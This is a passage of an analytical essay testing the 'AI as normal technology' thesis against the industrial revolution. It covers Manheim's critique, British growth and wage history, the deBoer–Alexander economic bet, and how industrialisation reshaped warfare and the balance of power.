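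| Transition | Early harms that ChatGPT listed |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Poorer diets, more infectious disease, more labour, shorter stature, steeper hierarchy |
| Writing | Easier taxation and control of labour by palaces and temples, long before ordinary people read for themselves |
| Metallurgy, especially iron | Weapons, conquest and inequality, alongside better ploughs |
| Fossil-fuelled industry | Crowded towns, child labour, pollution, disease, ruined artisans |
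| Electricity, computing and telecommunications | Surveillance, lost jobs, capture of people's attention, dependence on fragile networks |

Manheim got this list by asking ChatGPT a question he calls leading. He says that when he first asked more neutrally about near-term impact, the answers were all benefits, such as "cheap strong tools and weapons" for iron. He adds that ChatGPT had information about his earlier work, which biased its answers further. The table therefore shows that someone can make a case against each transition, but not that the case is right, since asking for the opposite case would probably have produced that too.

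Five is also a small number, as Manheim says, and the five cases are not independent. He regards the iron age as the tail end of the agricultural revolution, and nobody could have built a power grid without industry. He also says that technological revolutions may be the wrong comparison, and that the arrival of a cleverer species may be a better one. He thinks that with so few cases, beliefs about AI itself could easily outweigh the historical average.

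The last row is the weakest of the five, but it matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor because electricity is their own leading example. Surveillance and the capture of attention come mainly from computing and telecommunications, which ChatGPT's answer grouped with electricity only "reluctantly". A reader of the post objected that electricity and the telephone had spread much more smoothly than steam, and had been useful to people as soon as they were connected. The reply in the comments was that electrification was arguable but, taken alone, a far smaller revolution. That may be right, but it helps Narayanan and Kapoor. If one general-purpose technology can arrive fairly gently and another brutally, we are back at the weak conclusion that we can infer little about how a technology will arrive from its being general-purpose.

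Manheim also allows that some technologies were good from the start and stayed good, such as vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, and arguably refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. He explains that some inventions benefit people directly, while others change how people produce things or coordinate with one another, and these mostly strengthen those who are already powerful. The distinction is sensible, and AI as a tool for automating work seems to belong with the inventions that strengthen the powerful, though AI as a tool for finding drugs may not. But applying it takes a lot of judgement. When ChatGPT suggested the printing press as another benign technology, Manheim rejected it because religious wars and propaganda came before mass literacy. He accepted bicycles because trains had already transformed transport before they appeared. With so much decided case by case,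 we can't use the distinction to predict with any confidence where AI will fall.

Manheim is more convincing when he warns against reading much into the present. Thompson, writing in the same month, observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and American unemployment was under 5%, which he thought fitted the normal technology view. Manheim also sees little effect on overall employment so far, but he doesn't find it comforting. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods. Small early workshops saved people labour. The internet at first empowered individuals, most of them well educated or of high status, and only later mainly large corporations and the global elite. On this account, we should expect a pleasant first few years whether a good or a bad period follows. The point is fair, but it also means that even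 quite a lot of good news wouldn't refute his view.

Manheim puts the harmful period that followed the adoption of farming at ten thousand years and the one that followed industrialization at about a hundred. He suggests that AI might continue the trend, with a harmful period lasting only one extraordinarily bad year. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and their lengths don't show how severe the harm from AI would be. Manheim thinks severity matters enormously, because a short transition that included engineered plagues or nuclear war could be worse than a century of bad housing.

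Manheim finally offers odds, though he says he isn't very confident. He considers a 2040 in which artificial superintelligence exists and transhumanists, people who want technology to take humanity beyond its present limits, agree that the future has turned out at least moderately good. He puts the odds at 2:1, or about 67%, that people will then widely agree that there was a period when AI did more harm than good. These conditions weaken the bet. He excludes worlds that end in disaster, so the odds don't measure how likely disaster is. He also assumes superintelligence by 2040, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect, so the figure is not a forecast for a world in which AI stays normal.

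Manheim accepts the optimist's reply that the long-run gains were enormous. He is responding to an assumption he quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord, that technological progress has over the long term tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous. Manheim thinks this overlooks the transitions. Longer lives for later generations do not compensate a child who dies in a mill town, and most people care about what happens to them and their own children. The long-run gains are therefore a strong reply to anyone who thinks the industrial revolution was a disaster overall, but they do not make the label "normal" any more reassuring to people who will be alive during the change.

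### Two complaints about the word

Some other critics dislike the word "normal" for reasons that resemble this objection but work differently.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post on whether the name is a misnomer, one writer objects that the industrial revolution is too small a comparison, rather than too frightening a one. The writer took an interview with Narayanan to describe a fairly near future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. Industrial machines replaced muscle and simple, repetitive tasks, and people moved into mental work. The writer could not see what work would be left for people if machines took over that too. A commenter answered that an executive could delegate decisions to many narrow systems that don't think like a person, and the writer conceded that they might have misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor have since agreed that AI able to do virtually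 everything people do would not be normal if it came soon, so the dispute with them is mainly about how quickly it might come. But the objection is also a problem for anyone who uses the industrial revolution as a warning, since that period may be a poor guide to AI's effects in either direction.

Zuckerman worries that the word "normal" makes AI sound like something people understand. The subheading of Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The best answer is that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly say they are not claiming that normal technologies are predictable, and that the first generation to live with factories did not know what factories would do to them either. This rebuts the suggestion that AI is uniquely unpredictable, but it is not much comfort, since unpredictability is part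 of what made industrialisation so hard to manage.

### Whom does it hit?

The objection from the industrial revolution does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. They never argued that AI's effects would be mild because AI is normal, and they have explicitly rejected that inference.

The objection is much more effective against people who took comfort from the title, or who draw the same comfort from history without using the title. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay it criticizes is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true, myself included". *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes comfort from history in its headline: "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". That is a fair summary of two and a half centuries as a whole, but it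 doesn't fit many of the decades within them.

More careful readers can make a similar mistake. The Jotwell reviewer took the thesis to mean that laws against the catastrophic harms of advanced AI would be premature because legislators would aim at the wrong targets. The review cited the analogy with the start of industrialisation in support, but only half of the analogy supports that reading. The other half is that thinking about the industrial world and how to prepare for it would have been useful. A legislator in 1760 who followed both halves would not have tried to regulate power stations, but would have started work early on laws for factories.

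The objection still partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They chose a title that many people would read before the essay, or instead of it. They also use different precedents for different purposes. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan summed up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." The precedent for "mostly stay the same" is the internet, which over a few decades devastated some professions, helped people in the great majority of jobs and had small effects on productivity. The precedent for "everything will change" is the industrial revolution, but few people in Lancashire in 1840 would have said that things had mostly stayed the same. It isn't obvious that AI could have the scale of the industrial revolution and the smoothness of the internet.

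They expect a better transition this time, mainly because they think AI will spread slowly and people will keep control of it. Any reassurance their view offers has to come from those reasons, not from the word "normal". The industrial revolution is a hard test for both reasons, because it also took generations and people never lost control to the machines.

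## How far and how fast did industrialisation change economies and living standards?

Economic historians agree that industrialisation took generations, and over the past sixty years they have come to think it was slower still. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker in Britain grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. More recent estimates are about 0.3%. Over those thirty years, the older rate would have raised output per worker by nearly half, compared with about a tenth at the newer rate.

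### How fast Britain grew

Nobody compiled national accounts in 1800, so historians reconstruct them by estimating each industry's output from surviving records, such as imports of raw cotton, and adding the industries together, weighted by their share of the economy. Cotton output grew extremely fast, but cotton was a small industry at first, so a historian who gives it too much weight will overestimate growth in the whole economy. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley corrected for this in 1992, and their lower growth rates replaced most of the earlier ones. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues published year-by-year estimates, which differed for particular decades but showed much the same growth in output per worker over longer periods.

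*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that total output grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. At those rates, the economy was a little over five times as large in 1860 as in 1760. Much of the increase came from having more workers. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), using data from Broadberry and colleagues, finds that output per worker rose by only 64% between 1770 and 1860. Its growth slowed from 0.43% a year in the last three decades of the eighteenth century to 0.31% in the first three of the nineteenth, then rose to 0.92% between 1830 and 1860.

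Slow growth adds up to a large change if it lasts. An economy that grows by 1.5% a year is less than 5% larger after three years, and one bad harvest could hide that gain. Someone who looked at any three years of the industrial revolution would therefore have had little reason to think that anything unusual was happening. After seventy years, though, the same economy is about 2.8 times as large. Earlier bursts of invention had faded, but during the industrial revolution people kept improving on what they had, and growth continued.

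### What steam added

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but by 1830 steam had only just caught up with water power in Britain, with each supplying about 160,000 horsepower. Water was free, while Watt's low-pressure engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine did with five. Steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870.

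Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth using growth accounting, which divides growth into the parts due to extra labour and extra capital, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which covers better ways of using both. Growth in steam power is weighted by the share of national income that steam engines earned for their owners. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income. They therefore added 0.004 × 3.9, or roughly 0.02 percentage points, to annual growth in output per worker. Savings from cheaper steam power would also count, but Crafts assumed there were none in those decades.

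Railways and better boilers raised steam's contribution to productivity growth to 0.2 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1850, and to about 0.4 points over the next two decades. Crafts (2004), in the version published in the *Economic Journal*, dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. By the same method, computing and communications equipment added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists complained that they could not see any effect from computers.

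The method leaves out indirect benefits, such as the gains when firms use cheap power to reorganise their work or move closer together. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because canals had already let Manchester and Birmingham grow, and inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they may have been much larger after 1850. Counting them would raise the estimate of steam's contribution, but would also place more of that contribution after 1850.

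This is strong historical evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Steam, the leading general-purpose technology of the industrial revolution, took most of a century to have its full effect on productivity. Engineers had to improve it and users had to find out what it was good for, which are largely the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for expecting AI's effects to be slow. The evidence also weakens one step in the objection from the industrial revolution, which treats steam as the main cause of the upheaval. Before 1830 the upheaval came mostly from spinning machines, many of them powered by water. A critic can still point to steam's part in what happened after 1830, or argue that the first damage came from machines that were not general-purpose technologies. But neither argument supports the idea that a general-purpose technology disrupts a whole economy soon after its invention.

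### Did workers gain?

In the 1840s Friedrich Engels accused British industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economic historian Robert Allen called the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", a period when, on his estimates, output per worker rose much faster than wages. In the best-known version of the figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. Carl Benedikt Frey used these figures as a warning about AI in *The Technology Trap*, his 2019 book on automation.

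Crafts went back over the numbers. The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein, who in 1998 combined records of earnings with a new index of the cost of living. Allen kept Feinstein's earnings but used his own cost-of-living index, which raises the gain to 18%. The 46% should have been 39%, by Allen's own method. So wages rose a little less than half as much as output per worker, not a quarter as much. Crafts then redid the comparison with the newer output data:

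| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 |

Between 1770 and 1820, the average worker's real wage rose by only about 12%. Output per worker rose by only 16%, so owners had little extra to withhold. Wages fell behind output per worker mainly between 1820 and 1840, and had nearly caught up by 1850.

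Crafts also disputes the claim that workers' share of national income fell. Allen estimated that it fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimated that it rose to 60%. They disagree because they adjust wages for different prices. The prices of things like bread and rent determine what workers can buy with their wages, but the division of income depends on wages relative to the prices of the goods employers sell. British cloth became much cheaper and much of it was exported, so wages could rise relative to employers' prices without buying workers much more. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but that gain came from landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to under 9%.

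Optimists think workers did considerably better. Gregory Clark estimated that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. On Clark's figure, wages grew faster than output per worker, so there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either set of wage data, though he used the more pessimistic one partly to test whether Allen's conclusion would still hold. The four estimates range from 12% to 46.5% for the same country and period, so no single one is a firm basis for conclusions.

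The optimists have another argument that holds even if the pessimists' numbers are right. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. A gain of 12% is poor by modern standards but very good compared with a loss of 25%. This is a fair argument about what industry achieved, but it doesn't show whether families were better off than their grandparents.

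Averages also hide large differences between trades. Mechanical spinning at first made hand-loom weavers prosperous by giving them cheap yarn, and their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Farm labourers lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted in the early 1830s. Meanwhile, the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, as clerks' and supervisors' jobs multiplied. Total employment kept growing throughout, but this did not help older weavers.

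### Health and height

Wage indices don't measure mortality, which was far higher in the new industrial towns than in the countryside, a difference historians call the urban penalty. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when it was around 40 in England and Wales as a whole. Many of those who died were children.

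A reader of *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* pointed out that large cities had been unhealthy since Roman times. The industrial revolution exposed many more people to these conditions by drawing them into cities. By 1851 about half the population of England and Wales lived in towns. Many had moved there for better pay, so some of the rise in average wages was compensation for dirt, crowding and a shorter life. Counting the whole rise as a gain in living standards therefore overstates the improvement. Sewers and clean water made cities healthier, mostly in the second half of the nineteenth century.

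Manheim, who wrote that post, also says that more than a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. This can't be right, because Crafts reports that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers in 1851, many of them at home or in small workshops. The urban penalty affected everyone in the towns, including shopkeepers and servants who did not work with machines.

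Height is another measure of living standards, because children who are ill or underfed grow up shorter. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied the records of British military recruits and concluded that men became taller until some point in the early nineteenth century, but that those born in the 1830s and 1840s were shorter. This would fit the mortality figures well. But Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz point out that British soldiers were volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, taller and healthier men may stay out of the army, making the average recruit shorter even if the population is not. The evidence on deaths is more solid, and it is enough to show that life in the big towns in the 1830s was worse than the wage figures suggest.

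### A bet on a normal economy

In February 2026 Fredrik deBoer, a writer sceptical about AI, offered Scott Alexander a bet of $5,000 that the American economy would remain basically "normal" until 14 February 2029. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic statistics as the measure because anyone can check them, whereas terms such as artificial general intelligence allow people to "move the goalposts endlessly". He argued that if AI was about to transform everything, the effects should be visible in jobs, output, wages or the distribution of wealth.

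Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a forecasting site that uses play money, lists the seventeen conditions. DeBoer would lose if any one failed. Real GDP had to stay between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026. Labour productivity could not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. Unemployment could not exceed 18%, and no occupational category in the official statistics could lose half its jobs. The others set limits on share prices, inflation, profits, white-collar employment and pay, and inequality.

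Alexander did not take the bet as offered. The Substack post *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply: "My median for AGI is more like early 2030s". He added that large economic effects might take a few years more, and offered to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer was unimpressed. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he accused AI's boosters of making extravagant claims and retreating to longer periods when pressed, and the bet remained unsettled.

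That is a reasonable complaint about executives who had predicted that most office work would disappear within a year or two, but it is less fair to Alexander. DeBoer understandably picked him because he had helped to write *AI 2027*, but Alexander's own dates were later. In the scenario that *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) gives as most likely, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" around the end of that decade or soon afterwards. Someone who believes that should expect deBoer to win in 2029, and might even hesitate over 2036.

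### Industrial Britain under deBoer's rules

If someone had offered the same bet in Britain at various dates between 1760 and 1860, its growth conditions would be easy to apply, at least to averages.

| Condition | DeBoer's limit | Britain's fastest period |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP over three years | −30% to +35% | +7.4% (average for 1831–73) |
| Productivity over three years | +20% | +4.4% (average for 1830–40) |
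| Productivity in one year | +8% | +1.4% (average for 1830–40) |

The GDP figure of about 7.4% is three years of growth at 2.4% a year. To exceed deBoer's upper limit, the economy would have had to grow by 10.5% a year for three years, more than four times as fast. The productivity figures come from the table of output per worker. Output per worker rose by 15.4% in the 1830s, its best decade, so Britain did not achieve in any ten years of the industrial revolution the 20% growth that deBoer allowed in three. His condition concerns output per hour, which grew even more slowly if working hours lengthened in this period, as some historians believe.

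The 8% limit is less certain, because averages over a decade can't rule out a single unusual year. Output might have jumped by that much after a terrible harvest, but that would have been a recovery, so anyone who had bet on such a jump because of machines would have won by luck.

Prices fell steeply in the years after the Napoleonic Wars, almost certainly by more than the 2% a year that deBoer's bet permits, so the person betting on a normal economy would have lost at least once. The main causes were peace, better harvests and the return to the gold standard. DeBoer had run into the same difficulty. He explained in a comment on Kling's post that it was hard to choose limits that a disaster unrelated to AI would not break, since the pandemic had pushed American unemployment to 15%.

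The industrial revolution comes closest to failing the condition on occupations. The number of hand-loom weavers fell by 82% between 1820 and 1850, an average of about 16% every three years. That is well short of half, though the decline must have been faster at some times than at others. The result also depends on how finely the workforce is divided, since hand-loom weavers were one group within textiles, where total employment was growing. Kling and several traders on Manifold raised this objection to deBoer's wording, because a small American occupation could easily shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 without the rest of the country noticing. Hand-loom weaving was about that size. In Manifold's separate market on the individual conditions, traders at one point gave a 71% chance that no occupation would halve.

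The remaining thirteen conditions can't be applied. Britain had no regular figures for unemployment or the share of adults in work, and no statistics on professional and business services. It also had no equivalent of the S&P 500 or the Fortune 500, no programmers, and no wage premium for graduates. Historians can estimate inequality from social tables, in which contemporaries listed the number and income of families in each class, but the tables are decades apart, so they can't show a change over three years.

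Someone who bet on a normal economy would therefore have won on growth and productivity throughout the industrial revolution, except perhaps in an occasional year. They would also have won on both over ten years, the period Alexander proposed. An economy growing at 2.4% a year grows by 27% in a decade, which is within the limit. But DeBoer would have been unwise to accept the ten-year version without changing the numbers. Over ten years, growth of just over 3% a year would break the GDP limit, and productivity growth of 1.9% a year would break the productivity limit. America has reached both rates in good decades without AI.

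### What the test is good for

The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of diffusion. If AI follows the pattern of steam, even several times faster, national statistics will look ordinary for years. Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, also forecasts that AI will take decades, "like electricity or the internet". His bet runs until 2044.

It also means that a win for deBoer in 2029 would prove much less than he hopes. It would count against anyone who expects an economic explosion by then, but it would not be evidence against a second industrial revolution, because he would have won the same bet during the first. One Manifold trader complained that deBoer would win even if growth were just inside the limits, which would be unprecedented. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six to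 eight years, and thought that scepticism would then have been the wrong position.

According to TBPN Digest, deBoer also notes that the internet and the smartphone changed culture profoundly while American growth stayed close to its mid-1990s rate, and he expects AI to be similar. He is right about past growth, but growth could still either stay near that rate or rise sharply later. An observer in 1800 could have made the same argument about the spinning jenny, before growth accelerated.

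Slow growth is not evidence of a coming upheaval either, since most periods of slow growth in history led to more slow growth. To tell the difference in 1830, an observer would have had to look past the national totals to the amount of steam power in use, which had more than quadrupled in thirty years, or to weavers' pay. Both were changing fast while output per worker hardly changed.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll that American real GDP per head would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Britain's output per worker took between thirty and forty years after 1770 to rise by that much, so a win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence that AI was unlike any earlier general-purpose technology. If his side lost,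 it would remain unclear whether AI was as important as the steam engine or much less so.

### Has AI raised American productivity?

American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, according to TBPN Digest, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the past decade. That is also nearly double Britain's rate in the 1830s, but three years of such growth would add only about 8%, well short of deBoer's 20%. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson credits AI with the improvement. DeBoer is more cautious, and one good year is too little to settle the matter. He also points out that companies would rather blame AI for job cuts than admit to overstaffing or poor planning, so their accounts of AI's effects are weak evidence.

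Even a reliable estimate of AI's contribution so far would be a poor guide to its eventual size, as Britain's railways show. By 1855 investors had put the equivalent of 30% of a year's GDP into railways. By Crafts's figures, railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the first two decades of building and 0.26 points in the next two. Railways developed quickly by the standards of steam technology, but their largest contribution still came after the main lines were open.

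## How did industrialisation change warfare and the balance of power?

Britain's output grew slowly during industrialisation, but most of the world's grew even more slowly, and after several generations the gap had made a few countries far stronger than the rest. Critics who bring up the industrial revolution have this in mind when they say it changed warfare and the balance of power as radically as it changed work. They are mostly right, though historians disagree about how much of the change came from machines and how much had begun before them.

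### Who made the world's goods

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch made the best-known estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing. He included handicrafts, so cloth woven by hand in Bengal counts just as cloth from a Lancashire mill does.

| Year | Britain | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 32.8% | 24.5% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 29.8% | 17.6% |
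| 1860 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Bairoch's figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Nobody surveyed Chinese workshops in 1750, so he had to combine rough guesses about manufacturing per head and population. Angus Maddison, who compiled the most widely used long-run income estimates, thought Bairoch had put Asia too high relative to Europe. The direction of change is much more certain than the numbers. When people made nearly everything by hand, the most populous countries made the most goods.

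China's share of world manufacturing fell mainly because other countries grew. On Bairoch's figures, world manufacturing output grew about sevenfold between 1750 and 1913, while China's fell by only about a fifth. India's output fell by more than half, and historians still argue about the reasons. Cheap machine-made cloth was one, but the Mughal empire had broken up before that cloth arrived. Besides gaining power from its industry, Britain used its power to support that industry. It restricted imports of Indian printed cloth from about 1700 and, once it ruled India, kept the Indian market open to Lancashire cloth.

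Political control changed as much as manufacturing did. Daniel Headrick, a historian of technology, reports in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and more than 84% in 1914. These figures include Europe itself and independent countries that European settlers had founded, such as the United States. They also include deserts and forests where control was largely nominal. Even so, European power clearly expanded enormously in the nineteenth century.

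### Gunboats, rifles, railways and shells

Headrick thought historians of empire had written too much about why Europeans wanted colonies and too little about how they got them. Europeans had traded on the coasts of Africa and China for centuries without ruling the interior. In his account, industrial technology made conquest cheap enough to be worth attempting. Weapons mattered, and so did quinine, which protected Europeans in Africa against malaria.

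His leading example is the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer launched in 1839 for Britain's East India Company, which then governed much of India. The ship was 184 feet long but needed only five or six feet of water, so it could enter rivers where a large sailing warship would have run aground. Its two 60-horsepower engines drove it against wind and current. It carried two heavy pivot guns and a rocket launcher.

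The *Nemesis* reached China in November 1840, during the First Opium War, which Britain had begun after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. In January 1841, near the mouth of the Pearl River, one of its rockets blew up a war junk, and its crew then chased other junks through the shallows. The next year, steamers towed British sailing warships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain. British troops took Zhenjiang in July, and in August China's Qing government signed a treaty that gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade.

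Steam was only part of the reason Britain won its war with China. Most of the British guns were on sailing ships much like those of 1750, which could probably have beaten China's coastal forts without help from steamers. The steamers got the fleet far enough inland to threaten the capital's food supply. This took very little steam power. The *Nemesis*, one of the steamers, had 120 horsepower, less than a thousandth of what Britain's steam engines supplied in 1830.

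Guns changed later. A soldier with a muzzle-loading musket usually stood up to push powder and ball down the barrel, but a breech-loading rifle opens at the back, so he could reload it lying down. At Königgrätz in 1866, where Prussia defeated Austria, Prussian infantry with breech-loaders could fire about five times a minute, while the Austrians fired once or twice. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 fired around 500 rounds a minute. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with rifles, artillery, Maxim guns and river gunboats killed about 11,000 of its opponents and lost about fifty men.

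A country could buy guns without being able to make them. Ethiopia had almost no industry in 1896, but Emperor Menelik II's army had imported large numbers of modern rifles and some artillery, and it destroyed an Italian force at Adwa that year. Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years. Adwa is an exception to any rule that industrial countries beat non-industrial ones, though Menelik depended on foreign sellers for his weapons and faced one of the weaker European powers.

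Railways and telegraphs let governments assemble larger armies more quickly. In 1870, Prussia and its German allies moved more than 460,000 men to the French frontier in eighteen days. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) partly credit an efficient telegraph service for that mobilisation and the victory that followed. Beyond the end of the track, however, men walked and horses pulled the wagons, and the military historian Martin van Creveld has shown that the German armies in France lived largely on what they took from the countryside.

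Mass production mattered most in the First World War, when governments turned whole economies over to supplying the front. British factories made about half a million shells in 1914 and about 76 million in 1917. This increase depended on machine tools, chemical plants, a workforce used to factories and a state that could direct all of them, rather than on any single invention. A country without these could not have made up for the lack by buying better guns.

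### Was Europe already ahead?

European conquest began long before steam power. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757 and broke the power of the Marathas, its strongest Indian rivals, in 1818. It had no steam gunboats in either war. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and Indian taxes paid them.

Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), traces Europe's military advantage to changes between 1500 and 1800, including fortresses that could withstand cannon, drilled infantry and ships built around heavy guns. He argues that these changes explain how Europeans came to hold a third of the world's land before industry could have helped them much. The economic historian Philip Hoffman finds an underlying cause in politics. European rulers fought one another constantly and could raise heavy taxes to pay for it, so their armies and gunmakers had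 more practice than anyone else's in improving gunpowder weapons.

J. C. Sharman disputes this in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the large Asian states before the late eighteenth century, and that they expanded by relying on local allies and deferring to rulers they couldn't defeat. Tonio Andrade, a historian of China, argues that China roughly matched Europe in military technology until the mid-eighteenth century. He thinks it then fell behind partly because it had few serious wars between about 1760 and 1839, and so had little reason to improve its weapons.

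Parker and Hoffman's view implies that industrialisation extended a lead Europe already had, while Sharman's implies that it did more to create one. On either view, a critic can't attribute all of European dominance to general-purpose technologies, and India is the largest exception. The critic's case is much stronger for inland China and most of Africa, where Europeans had been on the coast for centuries but took control of the interior only after they had steamers, quinine and quick-firing guns.

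### Did wars become deadlier?

Estimates of war deaths are even less reliable than Bairoch's figures, because most of the dead in older wars were civilians who died of hunger and disease. Historians commonly give the ranges below, and the shares are rough calculations from them.

| War | Deaths (millions) | Share of world population | Share per year of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | 4.5–8 | about 1% | 0.03–0.05% |
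| Napoleonic Wars, 1803–15 | 3.5–6 | about 0.5% | 0.03–0.05% |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 20–30 | about 2% | 0.1–0.2% |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15–20 | about 1% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 60–80 | about 3% | 0.4–0.6% |

The Second World War killed far more people than the First World War or the Thirty Years' War. As a share of the world's population, though, the First World War was no worse than the Thirty Years' War, which Europeans fought with muskets, pikes and horses. The Thirty Years' War reduced the population of the German lands by between 15% and a third, while the Soviet Union lost about 14% of its people in the Second World War. An army without machines could ruin a region just as thoroughly, but it took much longer. Even after allowing for the larger population, the Second World War killed people at at least ten times the yearly rate of the Thirty Years'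 War.

The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China, is harder to classify. In the discussion under *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, one reader pointed out that it belonged on any list of the deadliest wars, and another replied that it supported the case against industry because the armies used mass-produced Western weapons. That reply is weak because most fighters had spears, swords and old-fashioned firearms, and most victims died of famine and disease. Western guns and steamers did matter in the last years of the war, particularly around Shanghai.

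Steven Pinker takes the opposite view in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that violence has declined over the long run. When he adjusts the death tolls of history's worst atrocities for world population, the Second World War comes ninth. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China comes first, but the estimate of 36 million deaths is based largely on a sharp drop in the census count, and many historians think officials lost count of people who were still alive. Pinker's case also relies heavily on the absence of war between great powers since 1945. The statistician Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that this peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

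Europe's great powers fought one another fairly little between 1815 and 1914, the century in which they industrialised, so industrialisation did not make war steadily worse. It did greatly increase the number of people a government could kill in a few years if it chose to fight with everything it had. Governments mostly chose not to fight that way until 1914, but then did so twice in thirty years, in the two world wars.

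### Ding's theory of rising powers

Some countries gained much more from industrialisation than others, and the country that invented a technology was not always the one that gained most. To explain this, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The usual theory holds instead that it rises by dominating the newest industries, such as cotton in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies have a large effect only when they reach the people who could use them, who for a technology like electricity work in nearly every sector of the economy.

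Spreading a technology takes people with the right skills. Ding argues that Britain did well in the first industrial revolution because it had many practical engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century, German chemists made more of the famous discoveries, but American firms spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Bairoch estimates that by 1913 the United States had 32% of world manufacturing, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding's best test is Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s. On the usual theory, it should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American firms in other industries adopted computers faster.

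In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues review the book favourably but identify several gaps. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He also objects that it leaves out politics, although the spread of a technology always creates losers who may resist it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that countries depend on one another for technology and can block its spread. They also ask whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If it could, a country might need fewer of the trained people on whom Ding's explanation depends.

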